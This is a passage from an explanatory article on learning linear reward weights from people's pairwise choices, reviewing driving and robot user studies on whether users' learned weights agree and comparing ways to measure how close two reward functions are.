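# Agreement between users' learned reward weights, and the choice between shared and personalised reward models

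## How reward weights are learned from one person's choices

A reward function is a rule that gives each possible behaviour of a machine a number, higher for better behaviour. In reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a program infers this rule from people instead of having someone write it by hand. In a common version, a person repeatedly chooses which of two behaviours they prefer, and the program finds the rule that best explains their choices. Since tastes differ, the program can learn a separate reward function for each person.

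Different people's learned reward functions are sometimes nearly the same. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) had ten people teach a simulated car to drive, and the ten learned rewards were very close together. Whether the next car should learn its own user's reward from scratch or use the one the first ten people seem to share depends on why the rewards agreed. The ten people may have wanted the same driving, or the method may have been unable to detect the differences between them. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the method works.

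### The reward and the question

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed the approach in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* for tasks that people find hard to demonstrate, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or making an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People also struggle to rate behaviour numerically. Even a competent demonstration can mislead. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Choosing between two options is easier, but each answer provides at most one bit of information.

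The early work assumes a linear reward. A designer first picks a handful of features, which are measured properties of a behaviour. For driving, Bıyık and Sadigh used the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to other vehicles. A single drive, or trajectory, then becomes a short list of feature values, φ, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

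The program learns only the weights w, which represent how much each feature counts for this person. The designer chooses the features and their exact formulas beforehand, and interpreting a weight requires knowing its feature's formula. For example, Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, defines the speed feature as the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, so a negative weight on it favours driving close to the limit.

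Each question fixes a scene (the starting state of the road and the other car's movements) and asks the user to choose between two trajectories, A and B, that their own car might follow. The calculation uses only the difference between the trajectories' feature values, φ(A) − φ(B), so if A and B have the same value for a feature, the answer gives no direct information about that feature's weight.

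People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, particularly when the two are close. The usual way to allow for this is the logistic choice model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B))))

When A and B have equal reward, the formula gives a 50% chance that the person chooses A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 95% if it is three points higher.

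### Updating the weights after an answer

The program starts with a probability distribution over candidate weight vectors. After each answer it multiplies the probability of every candidate by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way, which is Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w)

Suppose trajectories are scored on two features, speed and the gap to the next car, with higher scores for faster driving and larger gaps. Trajectory A scores 3 on speed and 1 on gap, and trajectory B scores 1 and 2, so A minus B is (2, −1). Suppose also that there are only three kinds of driver, all equally likely at the start. The hurried driver cares only about speed, with weights (1, 0), the cautious driver cares only about the gap, with weights (0, 1), and the mixed driver has weights (0.6, 0.8). A's total score is 2 points higher than B's under the hurried driver's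 weights, 0.4 higher under the mixed driver's, and 1 lower under the cautious driver's.

Now the person picks B. The choice model gives the hurried driver a 12% chance of picking B, the mixed driver 40% and the cautious driver 73%. Multiplying each figure by one third and rescaling so that they add up to one gives beliefs of about 10%, 32% and 58%. A single answer has shifted the belief a good deal without ruling out any of the three drivers. If the person is a hurried driver who pressed the wrong button, later answers can still correct the mistake.

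In the real method, the candidates are all weight vectors of length 1 or less, which form a solid ball. Sadigh begins with a uniform distribution over them. Each question divides the ball along the plane where A and B would tie, and the answer lowers the probability of the candidates on the wrong side. No simple formula describes the distribution after many answers, so the program represents it by random samples. To speed up the sampling, Sadigh replaces the logistic curve with a simpler one that leaves the candidates on the right side untouched and reduces the probability of the others exponentially. Bıyık and Sadigh take the average of the final distribution as their estimate of the person's weights.

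The calculation assumes that all of a person's answers come from one fixed w, and that each answer depends only on w and the pair on the screen. A person who gets tired or changes their mind halfway through violates this assumption.

### Why the weights have a length limit

A person who never errs picks A over B whenever w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change that sign, so error-free choices can reveal only the direction of w, that is, the ratios between the weights. Sadigh gives this reason for keeping w inside a ball of radius 1, as do Bıyık and Sadigh.

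The reason applies only to noiseless choices. Under the logistic model, the mixed driver in the example picks A 60% of the time, and doubling the weights raises this to 69%, so the length of the weight vector matters when choices are noisy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general result that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while noisy ones also carry information about how far apart their rewards are.

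The length of the weight vector w also reflects how consistently a person answers. Many versions of the model multiply the reward difference by a rationality coefficient β, which is high for people who rarely contradict their own reward. Only the product of β and w enters the formula, so no number of answers can separate β from the length of w, and the modeller has to fix one of them. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and represents the noise with a separate temperature, which is higher when choices are more random.

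A careful and a careless person with identical trade-offs should thus get weights that point in the same direction, which is what matters for comparing what people want. But the length limit also restricts how confident the model's predictions can be. With β fixed at 1 and the feature difference of (2, −1) from the example, no weight vector inside the ball predicts either choice with more than about 90% confidence. The model therefore predicts slightly erratic choices even for someone who would always give the same answer, and how erratic depends on the scale on which the designer measured the features.

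### Choosing the next question

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so asking random questions wastes people's time. Active querying uses the current distribution over w to choose the next question. Sadigh and colleagues' method, volume removal, searches for the pair of trajectories for which either answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidates as possible. In the two-feature example, a pair in which A was both faster and farther from the next car would be a poor choice, because all three drivers would lean towards A. However, volume removal has a flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical trajectories gets the best possible score, because no choice is harder to predict. Nearly identical pairs, such as merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, are hardly better. Their alternative, information gain, favours pairs where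 the program cannot predict the answer but the person would be sure of it. When each question depends on earlier answers, two users rarely see the same list, so an analyst cannot simply count their matching answers.

### One reward, many rewards, or something between

A shared reward model, one of three ways to use data from several people, fits a single w to everyone's choices and uses it for everyone. People who answered more questions have more influence on w unless the modeller corrects for this.

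The other extreme is to fit a separate w_u for each user u from that user's answers alone. Other users' tastes then don't affect w_u, but if u has answered five questions, w_u is based on those five answers and the starting distribution.

Partial pooling writes each user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

A penalty on the size of δ_u pulls it towards zero. When a user has given few answers, the penalty dominates and their estimated weights stay near the population average w̄. As answers accumulate, they outweigh the penalty. For example, if the population average were (0.6, 0.8) and a cautious user's own choices pointed to (0, 1), the estimate would start near the average and move towards (0, 1) as the user answered more questions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this form. Setting every δ_u to zero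 gives a single shared reward, so comparing the two versions measures what the personal terms add. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the same split to image generation and recommends it particularly when each user supplies only a few preference pairs. Because of the penalty, a small δ_u can mean either that the user resembles the average or that they haven't answered enough questions to show otherwise.

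Separate and partially pooled models both count as personalised reward models, because each fits at least some parameters to a single user.

### Convergence and agreement

The robotics papers use "convergence" to mean that the estimate approaches one person's true w as that person answers more questions. Sadigh measures this in simulation, using an artificial user whose true weights are known, by how closely the estimated weights point in the direction of the true ones. The score starts at 0 and approaches 1. The theoretical guarantees also concern this process, but they are weaker than they sound because they only bound how much of the volume of candidate weights the questions remove. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues concede that this reveals little about how good the learned reward is.

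"Agreement" means that different people's weights lie close together. It is separate from convergence, which means that the method's estimate of one person's weights has settled. The method can converge for each of ten people and find ten different sets of weights. If it stops long before converging, the ten estimates may look alike because they have barely moved from a common starting point.

### The same model with learned features

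Language-model developers use the same choice model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons, a person typically chooses between two answers to a prompt instead of two drives. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the standard formula, which is the logistic one above with β included.

Language models need different features because no designer can list in advance everything that makes an answer good. Instead, a neural network converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which serve as φ. A footnote in *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the Stanford ILIAD robotics group's own account of the ten-person study, calls the linear assumption mild for this reason. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) kept the hand-coded features for driving and trained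 a network on the pairwise answers to supply additional ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) combines learned features with separate weights for each user. It also keeps the active querying, choosing response pairs according to how uncertain the user's weights still are.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* likewise gives all users one set of learned features, which it calls a basis. The weights can be positive or negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. *The Missing Coefficients* rules out that kind of disagreement because its weights are non-negative. Sharing a basis also makes users' weights comparable. If each user had a separate network, one user's third weight would have no fixed relation to another's, and a comparison would have to use the rewards that the two networks give to the same answers.

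## What the user studies found

Agreement between users appeared in the first driving study that used active questions. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on artificial users and then on real people. Sadigh describes a study with people in the dissertation chapter that shares the paper's title. The participants compared short drives in a simple simulator with one other car on the road. The reward had five features, for the road's edges, the lane, speed, heading and collisions. The collision feature was a bell-shaped penalty around the other car, stretched along its direction of travel, so driving close behind the car was penalised more than driving at the same distance beside it.

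Each participant answered ten questions. For these participants, Sadigh replaced the uniform starting distribution with a reference distribution, then updated it using each person's answers.

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so Sadigh could not check the estimates directly. Instead, she had people rate, on a seven-point scale, the driving produced by three sets of weights: the learned ones, a slightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy. They preferred the learned weights. But most of them had ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concluded that the study did not yet show that people could use the method to personalise a car. She suspected that the weights were similar because of the features and the simulator. Katz and colleagues later tried to improve the features by learning extra ones.

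The ratings don't show whether a learned reward is personal or just generally good, because anyone who likes competent driving will prefer the learned weights to a distorted copy of them, no matter whose answers produced them. Ten answers are also very few for estimating five weights. Sadigh illustrated convergence on an artificial user by showing the weights after 200 questions. The shared starting distribution may therefore account for much of the similarity between users' weights.

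### The same ten people on two tasks

Bıyık and Sadigh collected far more answers, with ten users answering 150 questions. Their paper mentions no reference distribution to start from. The users also did two tasks, driving a car and tossing a ball, which makes this the most informative of the early studies.

The program chose the questions ten at a time. From a pool of half a million ready-made pairs of trajectories, it took the 200 whose answers it could predict least well. It then repeatedly dropped the less informative of the two most similar pairs until ten remained, which kept the questions in a batch from being nearly identical. However, the other car made the same movements in every driving question, so the study covered only a narrow range of traffic.

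In the driving task, which used four features (lane, speed, heading and collisions), eight of the ten users had weights that fit what Bıyık and Sadigh call natural driving behaviour. Bıyık and Sadigh describe the users' preferences as very close to each other and consistent with the 2017 result, and they attribute the similarity to the task. Too few questions are a less likely explanation for the similarity here than in Sadigh's study, because 70 questions, less than half of what each user answered, were enough to produce safe and sensible driving when the speed was fixed and the program only had to steer.

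The other two users differed from the rest on collisions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other mistook some of the collisions on the screen for near-misses, and thought them acceptable if they kept the car's speed up. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that these two users may have wanted a more aggressive style. That only partly fits the second user, who accepted close passes but did not knowingly accept crashes. The feature recorded these events as collisions, and the program could not detect the user's mistake, so it would have attributed the choice to a low weight on avoiding collisions. Users' learned weights can therefore differ because of how they perceive events as well as what they want.

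The estimates for these two users were also less certain than those for the other eight after the same 150 questions, possibly because no single set of weights explained their answers well. If a person sometimes recognises a collision and sometimes takes it for a near-miss, their answers will seem to contradict each other, and the distribution over weights will stay wide.

In the second task, a simulated robot tossed a ball towards two baskets, one green and one red. The reward again had four features: how far the ball went, how high it rose, how often it flipped and how close it landed to a basket. The same procedure now separated the users into four groups:

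- Some aimed for the green basket and considered the red one better than missing both.
- Three users preferred the red basket.
- Some preferred green to red, but also preferred a long throw that missed to a ball in the red basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the green one.
- The last group resembled the first, but its weights were much less certain, because these users did not know how to judge a ball that dropped between the baskets.

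The last group differs from the first more in certainty than in taste, so it would be safer to count three kinds of preference. The split is still much clearer than in driving.

The tossing features could represent this split even though none of them was labelled "green" or "red". The paper describes the basket feature as the distance to the closest basket, so a ball in either basket would score the same on that feature. A preference for one basket therefore had to appear in another feature's weight, most plausibly that of distance thrown, since the third group's reasoning implies that the green basket was farther away.

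A small feature set therefore doesn't force users' weights to agree by itself. The people, the way of choosing questions and the number of features were the same in both tasks, but users' weights mostly agreed for driving and not for tossing. This rules out the simplest version of Sadigh's suspicion, that a handful of features is too few to show any differences between people. The driving features could still have been the wrong ones to show such differences. The result also doesn't show that people really want the same driving, because the tasks differed in other ways. Nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and not hit anything, whereas either basket is a reasonable choice.

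Bıyık and Sadigh plotted the distributions of the weights and sorted the users into groups, but they gave no numerical threshold for "very close" and no rule for deciding when two users belong to different groups. Another analyst might therefore group the users differently, particularly those whose estimated weights were uncertain.

The journal version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), should not count as a second confirmation, because its listed additions to the conference paper include a new algorithm for choosing batches and all of the simulation results, but not the user study. Biyik and colleagues recommend asking several people at once when they share the same or similar preferences, because a batch of questions can go to many users in parallel. The method assumes this similarity, so the time saved is worthwhile only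 if someone has established it beforehand.

### Agreement on some features and not on others

The results of the third driving study are less uniform. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) studied whether one person's preferences change during a drive. A driver who has just let another car merge may be annoyed and refuse to let the next one in. If the program fits a single set of weights to both choices, the change of mood looks like noise.

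Basu and colleagues therefore linked the questions. Participants watched a short clip that set the scene, chose between two continuations, and then chose between two continuations of the one they had picked. The program learned two sets of weights per person, one for each mode or mood, and a rule for how the events of the drive moved the person between modes. The features were speed, alignment with the road, and closeness to the road's edge, the lane centre and other cars.

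Ten people took part. Basu and colleagues first learned general weights from 50 of the linked questions and used the result as every participant's starting point, so that the program would begin from something like legal driving. Sadigh's study also started from a non-uniform distribution.

The participants agreed closely on speed, which had a high positive weight, and on closeness to other cars, which had a high negative one. They varied widely on keeping to the lane centre and on distance from the road's edges, according to the caption of the figure that plots the weights. The main text differs slightly, naming staying on the road and alignment with the road as the features that varied more. Both lists concern the car's position or direction on the road.

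The evidence that users disagree on some weights is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they agree on speed and collisions. A common starting point pulls users' estimates together, which could explain the similar weights on speed and collisions but not the spread in the others. However, the figure combines all ten users and both modes, so a wide curve could mean that users differ, that their individual estimates are imprecise, or both.

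Basu and colleagues also observe that legal driving is a very small part of the space of possible rewards. Most conceivable weight vectors describe a car that nobody would accept, such as one that seeks out collisions, so any two acceptable drivers will look alike when measured against the whole space. They make this remark about the two modes of a single user, which turned out to be nearly identical, and not about agreement between users. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, the dissertation that includes this study, Basu (2019) also separates the two comparisons, reporting that users varied widely on two features but that each user's two sets of weights did not differ significantly.

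The argument could still apply to differences between users, but it would be incomplete. All ten participants started from legal driving and still differed on the lane and the road's edges. Legal driving evidently leaves room for noticeable differences of taste, at least on some features.

To compare the two modes, Basu and colleagues computed the reward of an average drive under each set of weights. The results differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the user. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where each feature's scale starts. For example, adding a constant to the speed feature changes the reward of every drive by the same amount, which changes the percentage but doesn't affect any choice between two drives.

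The study may also have asked too few questions. Basu and colleagues write that they would need more to separate the modes within legal driving, and their simulations support this. They plotted learning from artificial users over 600 questions when the answers contained no errors, and over 2,000 when they did. They add that their simulator may have been too unrealistic to make anyone angry or frustrated, in which case the second mode may never have occurred.

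As a check, participants rated how much they would like to ride in a car that used the weights learned from them. These weights scored higher than altered copies and a random alternative. These ratings have the same limit as Sadigh's, since no participant rated driving learned from another participant.

An earlier experiment in Basu's dissertation showed that how people drive is a poor guide to how they want to be driven. Participants drove in a simulator and returned for a second session, in which they compared their own driving, without knowing it was theirs, with a more defensive and a more aggressive style. They tended to choose a more defensive style, mistakenly believing it was their own, and their actual styles showed little correlation with the styles they took to be theirs. People who drive quite differently could therefore still want similar rides, so differences in driving style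 are weak evidence against a finding of similar reward weights.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a related study, collected data that could be used to compare users but did not report a comparison. Ten participants taught a car with seven driving features. Each answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 that came with a follow-up question about which feature had mattered most. The program learned two rewards per person, one from each kind of question, and in test scenes the participants chose the driving from the reward learned with follow-up questions 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the follow-up question helps the program learn what a person wants, but it does not show whether the ten participants wanted different things.

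In the study's pilot, the average rationality coefficient β was 1.6 with ordinary comparisons and 5.65 with the follow-up question. If one drive is better than another by 0.4 points, as for the mixed driver in the earlier example, a person with the lower β picks the better drive about 65% of the time and a person with the higher β about 91%. The improvement may come partly from the choice of questions, because the program favoured pairs that differed on only a few features. Whatever the cause, more consistent answers let researchers detect smaller differences between people with the same number of questions.

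### Studies from 2025 and 2026

These driving results are seven to nine years old, and newer work has done little to confirm or overturn them. Many recent papers about learning from users or adapting to them have a different purpose, and their study designs could not reveal agreement between users.

Some user studies give every participant the same goal. In the study in *CRED* (2026), people answered six comparisons for each of two tasks, in which a robot moved over a table or found its way outdoors. The researchers then compared the learned weights with a fixed set they had chosen. In the table task, for example, passing over electronics had a weight of −2.0, against −0.1 for passing over fruit. Before the outdoor task, they told participants that routes across grass might use more energy. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a similar design, in which participants saw three trajectories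 that were good under a predetermined reward and then answered ten questions in each of two tasks. This design is sensible for testing whether a method recovers a known reward. But if all the participants end up with the same weights, that shows they understood the goal, and the researchers will count any difference in taste as an error.

Other projects personalise a car's driving without learning the weights from users' choices. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that lets the user set the preference weights directly and change them without retraining. *Drive My Way* (2026) derives the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort from a spoken-style instruction and the traffic situation, and experts then revise them. Both systems can drive in different ways, but neither paper measures how much real users' weights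 would differ.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports clearly different weights for three passengers, but the passengers are simulated and the researchers built them to differ. One of them, Alice, reacts only to speed, and the program gave speed 87% to 98% of her total weight, whether she was slightly, moderately or highly susceptible to motion sickness. This shows that the method can find a large difference when one exists.

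The results for a second simulated passenger, Bob, are harder to interpret. Motion sickness had the largest weight when his susceptibility to it was low or medium, but most of the weight moved to speed and acceleration when it was high. The paper warns against treating these weights as estimates of the coefficients in Bob's simulated emotions, because they only describe how much each feature helped explain his choices. If the same is true of real passengers, two people's weights could differ even if they care about the same things equally.

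The closest recent evidence about real people comes from *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), a robot-assistance study of how a feature's importance changes with the situation. For example, someone may want a robot to keep away from a stove only when the stove is on. Before answering the program's questions, 12 participants described in their own words how they wanted the robot to treat its distance from a person and from a stove. On distance from a person, six shared a general preference, two shared a variant of it and four had preferences of their own. On distance from the stove, seven shared a general preference and five described individual variations.

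This resembles the 2019 driving result in that users shared core preferences but differed on others, though the two results are not directly comparable. The counts here come from written descriptions, not learned weights. A single reviewer grouped people who answered in general terms together and separated those who gave concrete details unless the details matched exactly. This method could separate two people with the same wishes because one wrote more, or group people whose wishes differed because their answers were vague.

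The study also gives an example of two users whose learned features differed mainly when the stove was off. One user was then equally happy with the robot anywhere, while the other still wanted it to avoid the space directly above the stove. If the program had asked about the robot only while the stove was on, the two users would have looked much more alike.

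## What it means for two reward functions to be close

Bıyık and Sadigh called their users' driving preferences very close but gave no number. Any number would depend on what "close" means, and it can mean at least three things. Two people's weights may be similar, their weights may predict similar choices, or the best driving by one person's weights may also suit the other person. These are often true together, but one can be true without the others.

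### Similar weights

Error-free choices reveal only the ratios between weights, so it makes sense to compare the directions of two weight vectors and ignore their lengths. Cosine similarity does this. For two people with weights w and v, it is

cos θ = (w·v) / (‖w‖ × ‖v‖)

where θ is the angle between the vectors and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Robotics papers usually call this "alignment" and use it to measure convergence, but the formula works equally well for two users.

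The straight-line distance between the vectors is a worse measure. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (*STARC*, 2023) point out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference, while two very small rewards can be close together and express opposite preferences. The second problem could arise in the driving studies. If the starting distribution is uniform, every user's estimate begins at the centre of the ball of candidates. After a few answers, two users with opposite tastes could have short weight vectors that are close together, even though their cosine is negative.

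Even a high cosine doesn't guarantee the same choices. The mixed driver from the earlier example has weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on the gap to the next car. Suppose a brisker driver has weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. Both drivers then choose between option (1, 0), which scores 1 on speed and 0 on gap, and option (0, 1), which scores the reverse. The mixed driver prefers (0, 1), by 0.8 to 0.6, and the brisker driver prefers (1, 0) by the same margin.

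### Similar choices

One pair of options doesn't show how often the two drivers would differ. The disagreement rate is the share of comparisons in which the two sets of weights favour different options:

D(w, v) = P(w·Δ and v·Δ have opposite signs), where Δ = φ(A) − φ(B)

If the feature differences Δ point in every direction equally often, this rate equals θ/π, with θ in radians. With two features, a person with weights w is indifferent between A and B when Δ is at right angles to w, so each person has a line of indifference, and the two lines cross at the angle θ. The people disagree about any Δ that falls in the two wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full 2π, a share of θ/π. For the mixed and brisk drivers this is about 9%. The formula also holds with more features, because only the part of Δ in the plane of w and v affects the two signs.

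Real comparisons do not point in every direction equally often, so the rate at which two users disagree depends on the questions as well as on their weights. The mixed and brisk drivers would disagree every time if every question offered one unit more speed for one unit less gap, but never if one option were always better on both features. Active querying favours pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, so two users may disagree more often on its questions than in ordinary driving.

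The disagreement rate also compares only the options that each set of weights favours, and people do not always choose those options. Under the logistic model with β = 1, the mixed driver picks (0, 1) about 55% of the time and the brisk driver about 45%. The two would therefore give different answers to this question 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for two mixed drivers, so it would be hard to distinguish the drivers from a few answers to it.

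A stricter test would compare the predicted choice probabilities. Weights of (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 and always rank options the same way, but the second set predicts more consistent choices. A difference in consistency alone is a poor reason to give two people different reward functions.

Some recent work measures agreement over comparisons with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced it to check how well a reward function matches a person's rankings. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the formula is

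TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ and Y₀ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. Without ties, the coefficient is 1 − 2D, so a disagreement rate D of 9% corresponds to 0.82.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare a learned reward function with the true one. It does this instead of testing the best behaviour under the learned reward, partly because finding that behaviour takes a lot of computation or is infeasible in long tasks. The coefficient also compares the order of all the trajectories in a large and varied set, while a test of the best behaviour covers only the top of the list.

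### Similar best behaviour

For someone who has to ride in the car, the top of the list may be what matters. Regret measures how much a person loses when the machine acts on someone else's weights. Following Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let ρ(w) be the best available trajectory under weights w. The regret of a person with weights v is then

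Regret = v·φ(ρ(v)) − v·φ(ρ(w))

It is zero if the trajectory chosen with w is as good for this person as the one chosen with v.

Regret can be zero even when the two weight vectors are orthogonal. The hurried driver from the earlier example has weights (1, 0) and the cautious driver has weights (0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0. The drivers would disagree on half of all comparisons if the feature differences pointed in every direction equally often. Suppose the car can choose between trajectories that score (3, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 2) on speed and gap. Both drivers want (3, 3), so neither loses anything if the car uses the other's weights. But if roadworks rule out (3, 3), the hurried driver wants (2, 1) and the cautious driver wants (1, 2), and each loses one point of reward if the car uses the other's weights.

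Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, make the same objection to judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, a program that has learned to rank A first but C above B will still correctly go to A. If A is unavailable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite.

Data on behaviour may not contain the information needed to detect such a difference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a program can infer by watching someone who is still learning how to act. It orders measures of closeness from weak ones, which require only the same best action, to strong ones, which require the same reward values throughout. If the only assumption is that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the program can find the best action, but no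 algorithm is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward. If the learner's errors settle into the logistic pattern, in which worse actions are chosen less often, the program can also estimate the reward values once it fixes their overall level. People who make occasional mistakes of this kind therefore reveal more about their second and third choices than people who always end up with their favourite.

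Two people can also have very different regrets under each other's weights. Suppose the available trajectories score (10, 0), (9, 10) and (0, 0) on speed and gap. The hurried driver prefers the first and the cautious driver the second. Using the cautious driver's weights gives the hurried driver 9 points of speed instead of 10, while using the hurried driver's weights gives the cautious driver 0 points of gap instead of 10. A single symmetric number, such as the cosine, can't represent this difference.

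Comparing losses between people requires a common scale, because the length of a weight vector is partly conventional. Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst results the person could get. In the last example, this gives 10% for the hurried driver and 100% for the cautious one. Wilde and colleagues instead use relative reward, which is the reward a person gets divided by the most they could get. That ratio depends on where each feature's scale starts, as do Basu and colleagues' percentages for the two driving modes.

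A small angle θ between two people's weights often causes very little regret. Suppose the feature values the car can reach fill a circle of radius 1. Each person's best point is on the edge, in the direction of their weights, and using the other person's best point gives a regret of 1 − cos θ. For the mixed and brisk drivers this is 0.04, or 2% of the range between the best and worst points, although they disagree on 9% of evenly spread comparisons. The regret is small because moving a little way along a rounded edge near the best point hardly changes the reward. If the set has sharp corners, a small change in weights either leaves the best point where it is or moves it to a different corner.

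Wilde and colleagues found a large gap between the similarity of the weights and the reward earned in a driving simulation with ten features. Simulated users answered 20 questions, using a slider to show how strongly they preferred one drive to the other. The average cosine between true and learned weights was 0.86 with one way of choosing questions and 0.76, an angle of about 41°, with another. In both cases the learned weights led to driving that earned practically all the available reward. The experiment used a fixed set of 200 trajectories, which probably helped, because when the choice is limited, the same trajectory scores highest under many different weights.

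Wilde and colleagues also explain why they report both measures. The cosine doesn't depend on any particular road or scene, but unless it is exactly 1, it doesn't directly show how good the resulting behaviour is. Relative reward does, but only for the scenes in which the researchers compute it. They suggest adding test scenes that the program did not use for learning.

### Why raw weights can mislead

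Comparing weights is difficult partly because their sizes depend on the features' units. Suppose two passengers both value a larger gap, but one likes speed and the other dislikes it. With the gap in metres, their weights on gap and speed are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine is 0. If the designer records the gap in tens of metres instead, the gap values become ten times smaller, so the weights on them must be ten times larger to describe the same preferences. The weights are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine is 0.98, even though the passengers would make the same choices as before and still disagree about speed.

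The formula θ/π has the same problem. It gives 50% with the first units and about 6% with the second, because "every direction equally often" describes a different set of comparisons in each case. Counting disagreements over a fixed list of actual drives gives the same answer in any units.

A large weight that everyone shares can also hide a disagreement. Basu and colleagues' participants shared strong weights on speed and closeness to other cars, so a single cosine over all the weights would mostly reflect those weights and not the ones on which they differed.

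A second difficulty arises when features rise and fall together. If every question asks whether to stay behind a lorry or move into an empty lane, changing lanes always gives both more speed and a larger gap. The hurried and cautious drivers will both change lanes, for different reasons, so it is hard to tell from their answers which feature either of them cares about. Two people with identical tastes could also get quite different weights, because many combinations of weights on speed and gap fit the answers.

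Both problems become smaller if one compares the rewards that the weights produce instead of the weights themselves. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which records how widely each one varies and how they vary together. When the differences average zero, the correlation between the two people's reward differences is

r = wᵀΣv / √((wᵀΣw)(vᵀΣv))

This reduces to the cosine if all features vary equally and independently. Changing a feature's units alters both the weights and Σ, but the changes cancel out. If the feature differences also follow a normal distribution, the disagreement rate is arccos(r)/π. For the hurried and cautious drivers, r is the correlation between speed and gap. At a correlation of 0.9, the drivers disagree on about 14% of comparisons instead of 50%, even though their weights are at right angles.

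### The finding that weights hardly matter

Psychologists found a similar result with linear formulas that predict outcomes such as a student's later grades. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions, replacing the weights of a fitted regression with equal weights loses almost no accuracy on the original data, and showed that equal weights are more robust than the fitted ones. Robyn Dawes's 1979 article *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* covers a wider class of formulas, whose weights are chosen by intuition, derived by imitating an expert's judgements, or set equal. It presents evidence that even these formulas predict numerical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition does.

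According to Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), the result holds only if each predictor has some validity of its own and all of them are on comparable scales. An analyst also has to know whether a higher score on each predictor is good or bad, to avoid adding some with the wrong sign.

Applied to reward learning, the finding suggests that a shared reward could predict many people's choices well even if their weights differ. Good predictions from shared weights would then be weak evidence that everyone has the same weights. How far this holds depends on whether the features conflict. Take a person who gives one feature four times the weight of the other, and compare them with someone who weights the two equally. Suppose both features vary equally and their differences follow a normal distribution:

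- If the features have a correlation of 0.5, the two people's rewards have a correlation of 0.94, and they disagree on about 11% of comparisons.
- If the features have a correlation of −0.9, so that gaining on one usually means losing on the other, the correlation between the rewards falls to 0.36 and they disagree on about 38%.

Features often conflict among the options a machine seriously considers. Many possible driving trajectories may be bad in every respect, and almost any sensible weights will reject them. Most of the remaining trajectories do better on one feature but worse on another, such as going faster but leaving a smaller gap. Wainer's result is therefore more useful for predicting choices across a wide mix of good and bad options than for picking the best option for a particular person. It also doesn't cover a feature that one person likes and another dislikes, since no single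 sign for its weight suits both.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

So far the reward has been a weighted sum for a whole trajectory. Many reward functions, including those computed by neural networks, instead give a number to each step, in which the machine takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Two reward functions can give very different numbers to the same steps and still have the same best behaviour.

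Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one harmless change. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and changes the reward of each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

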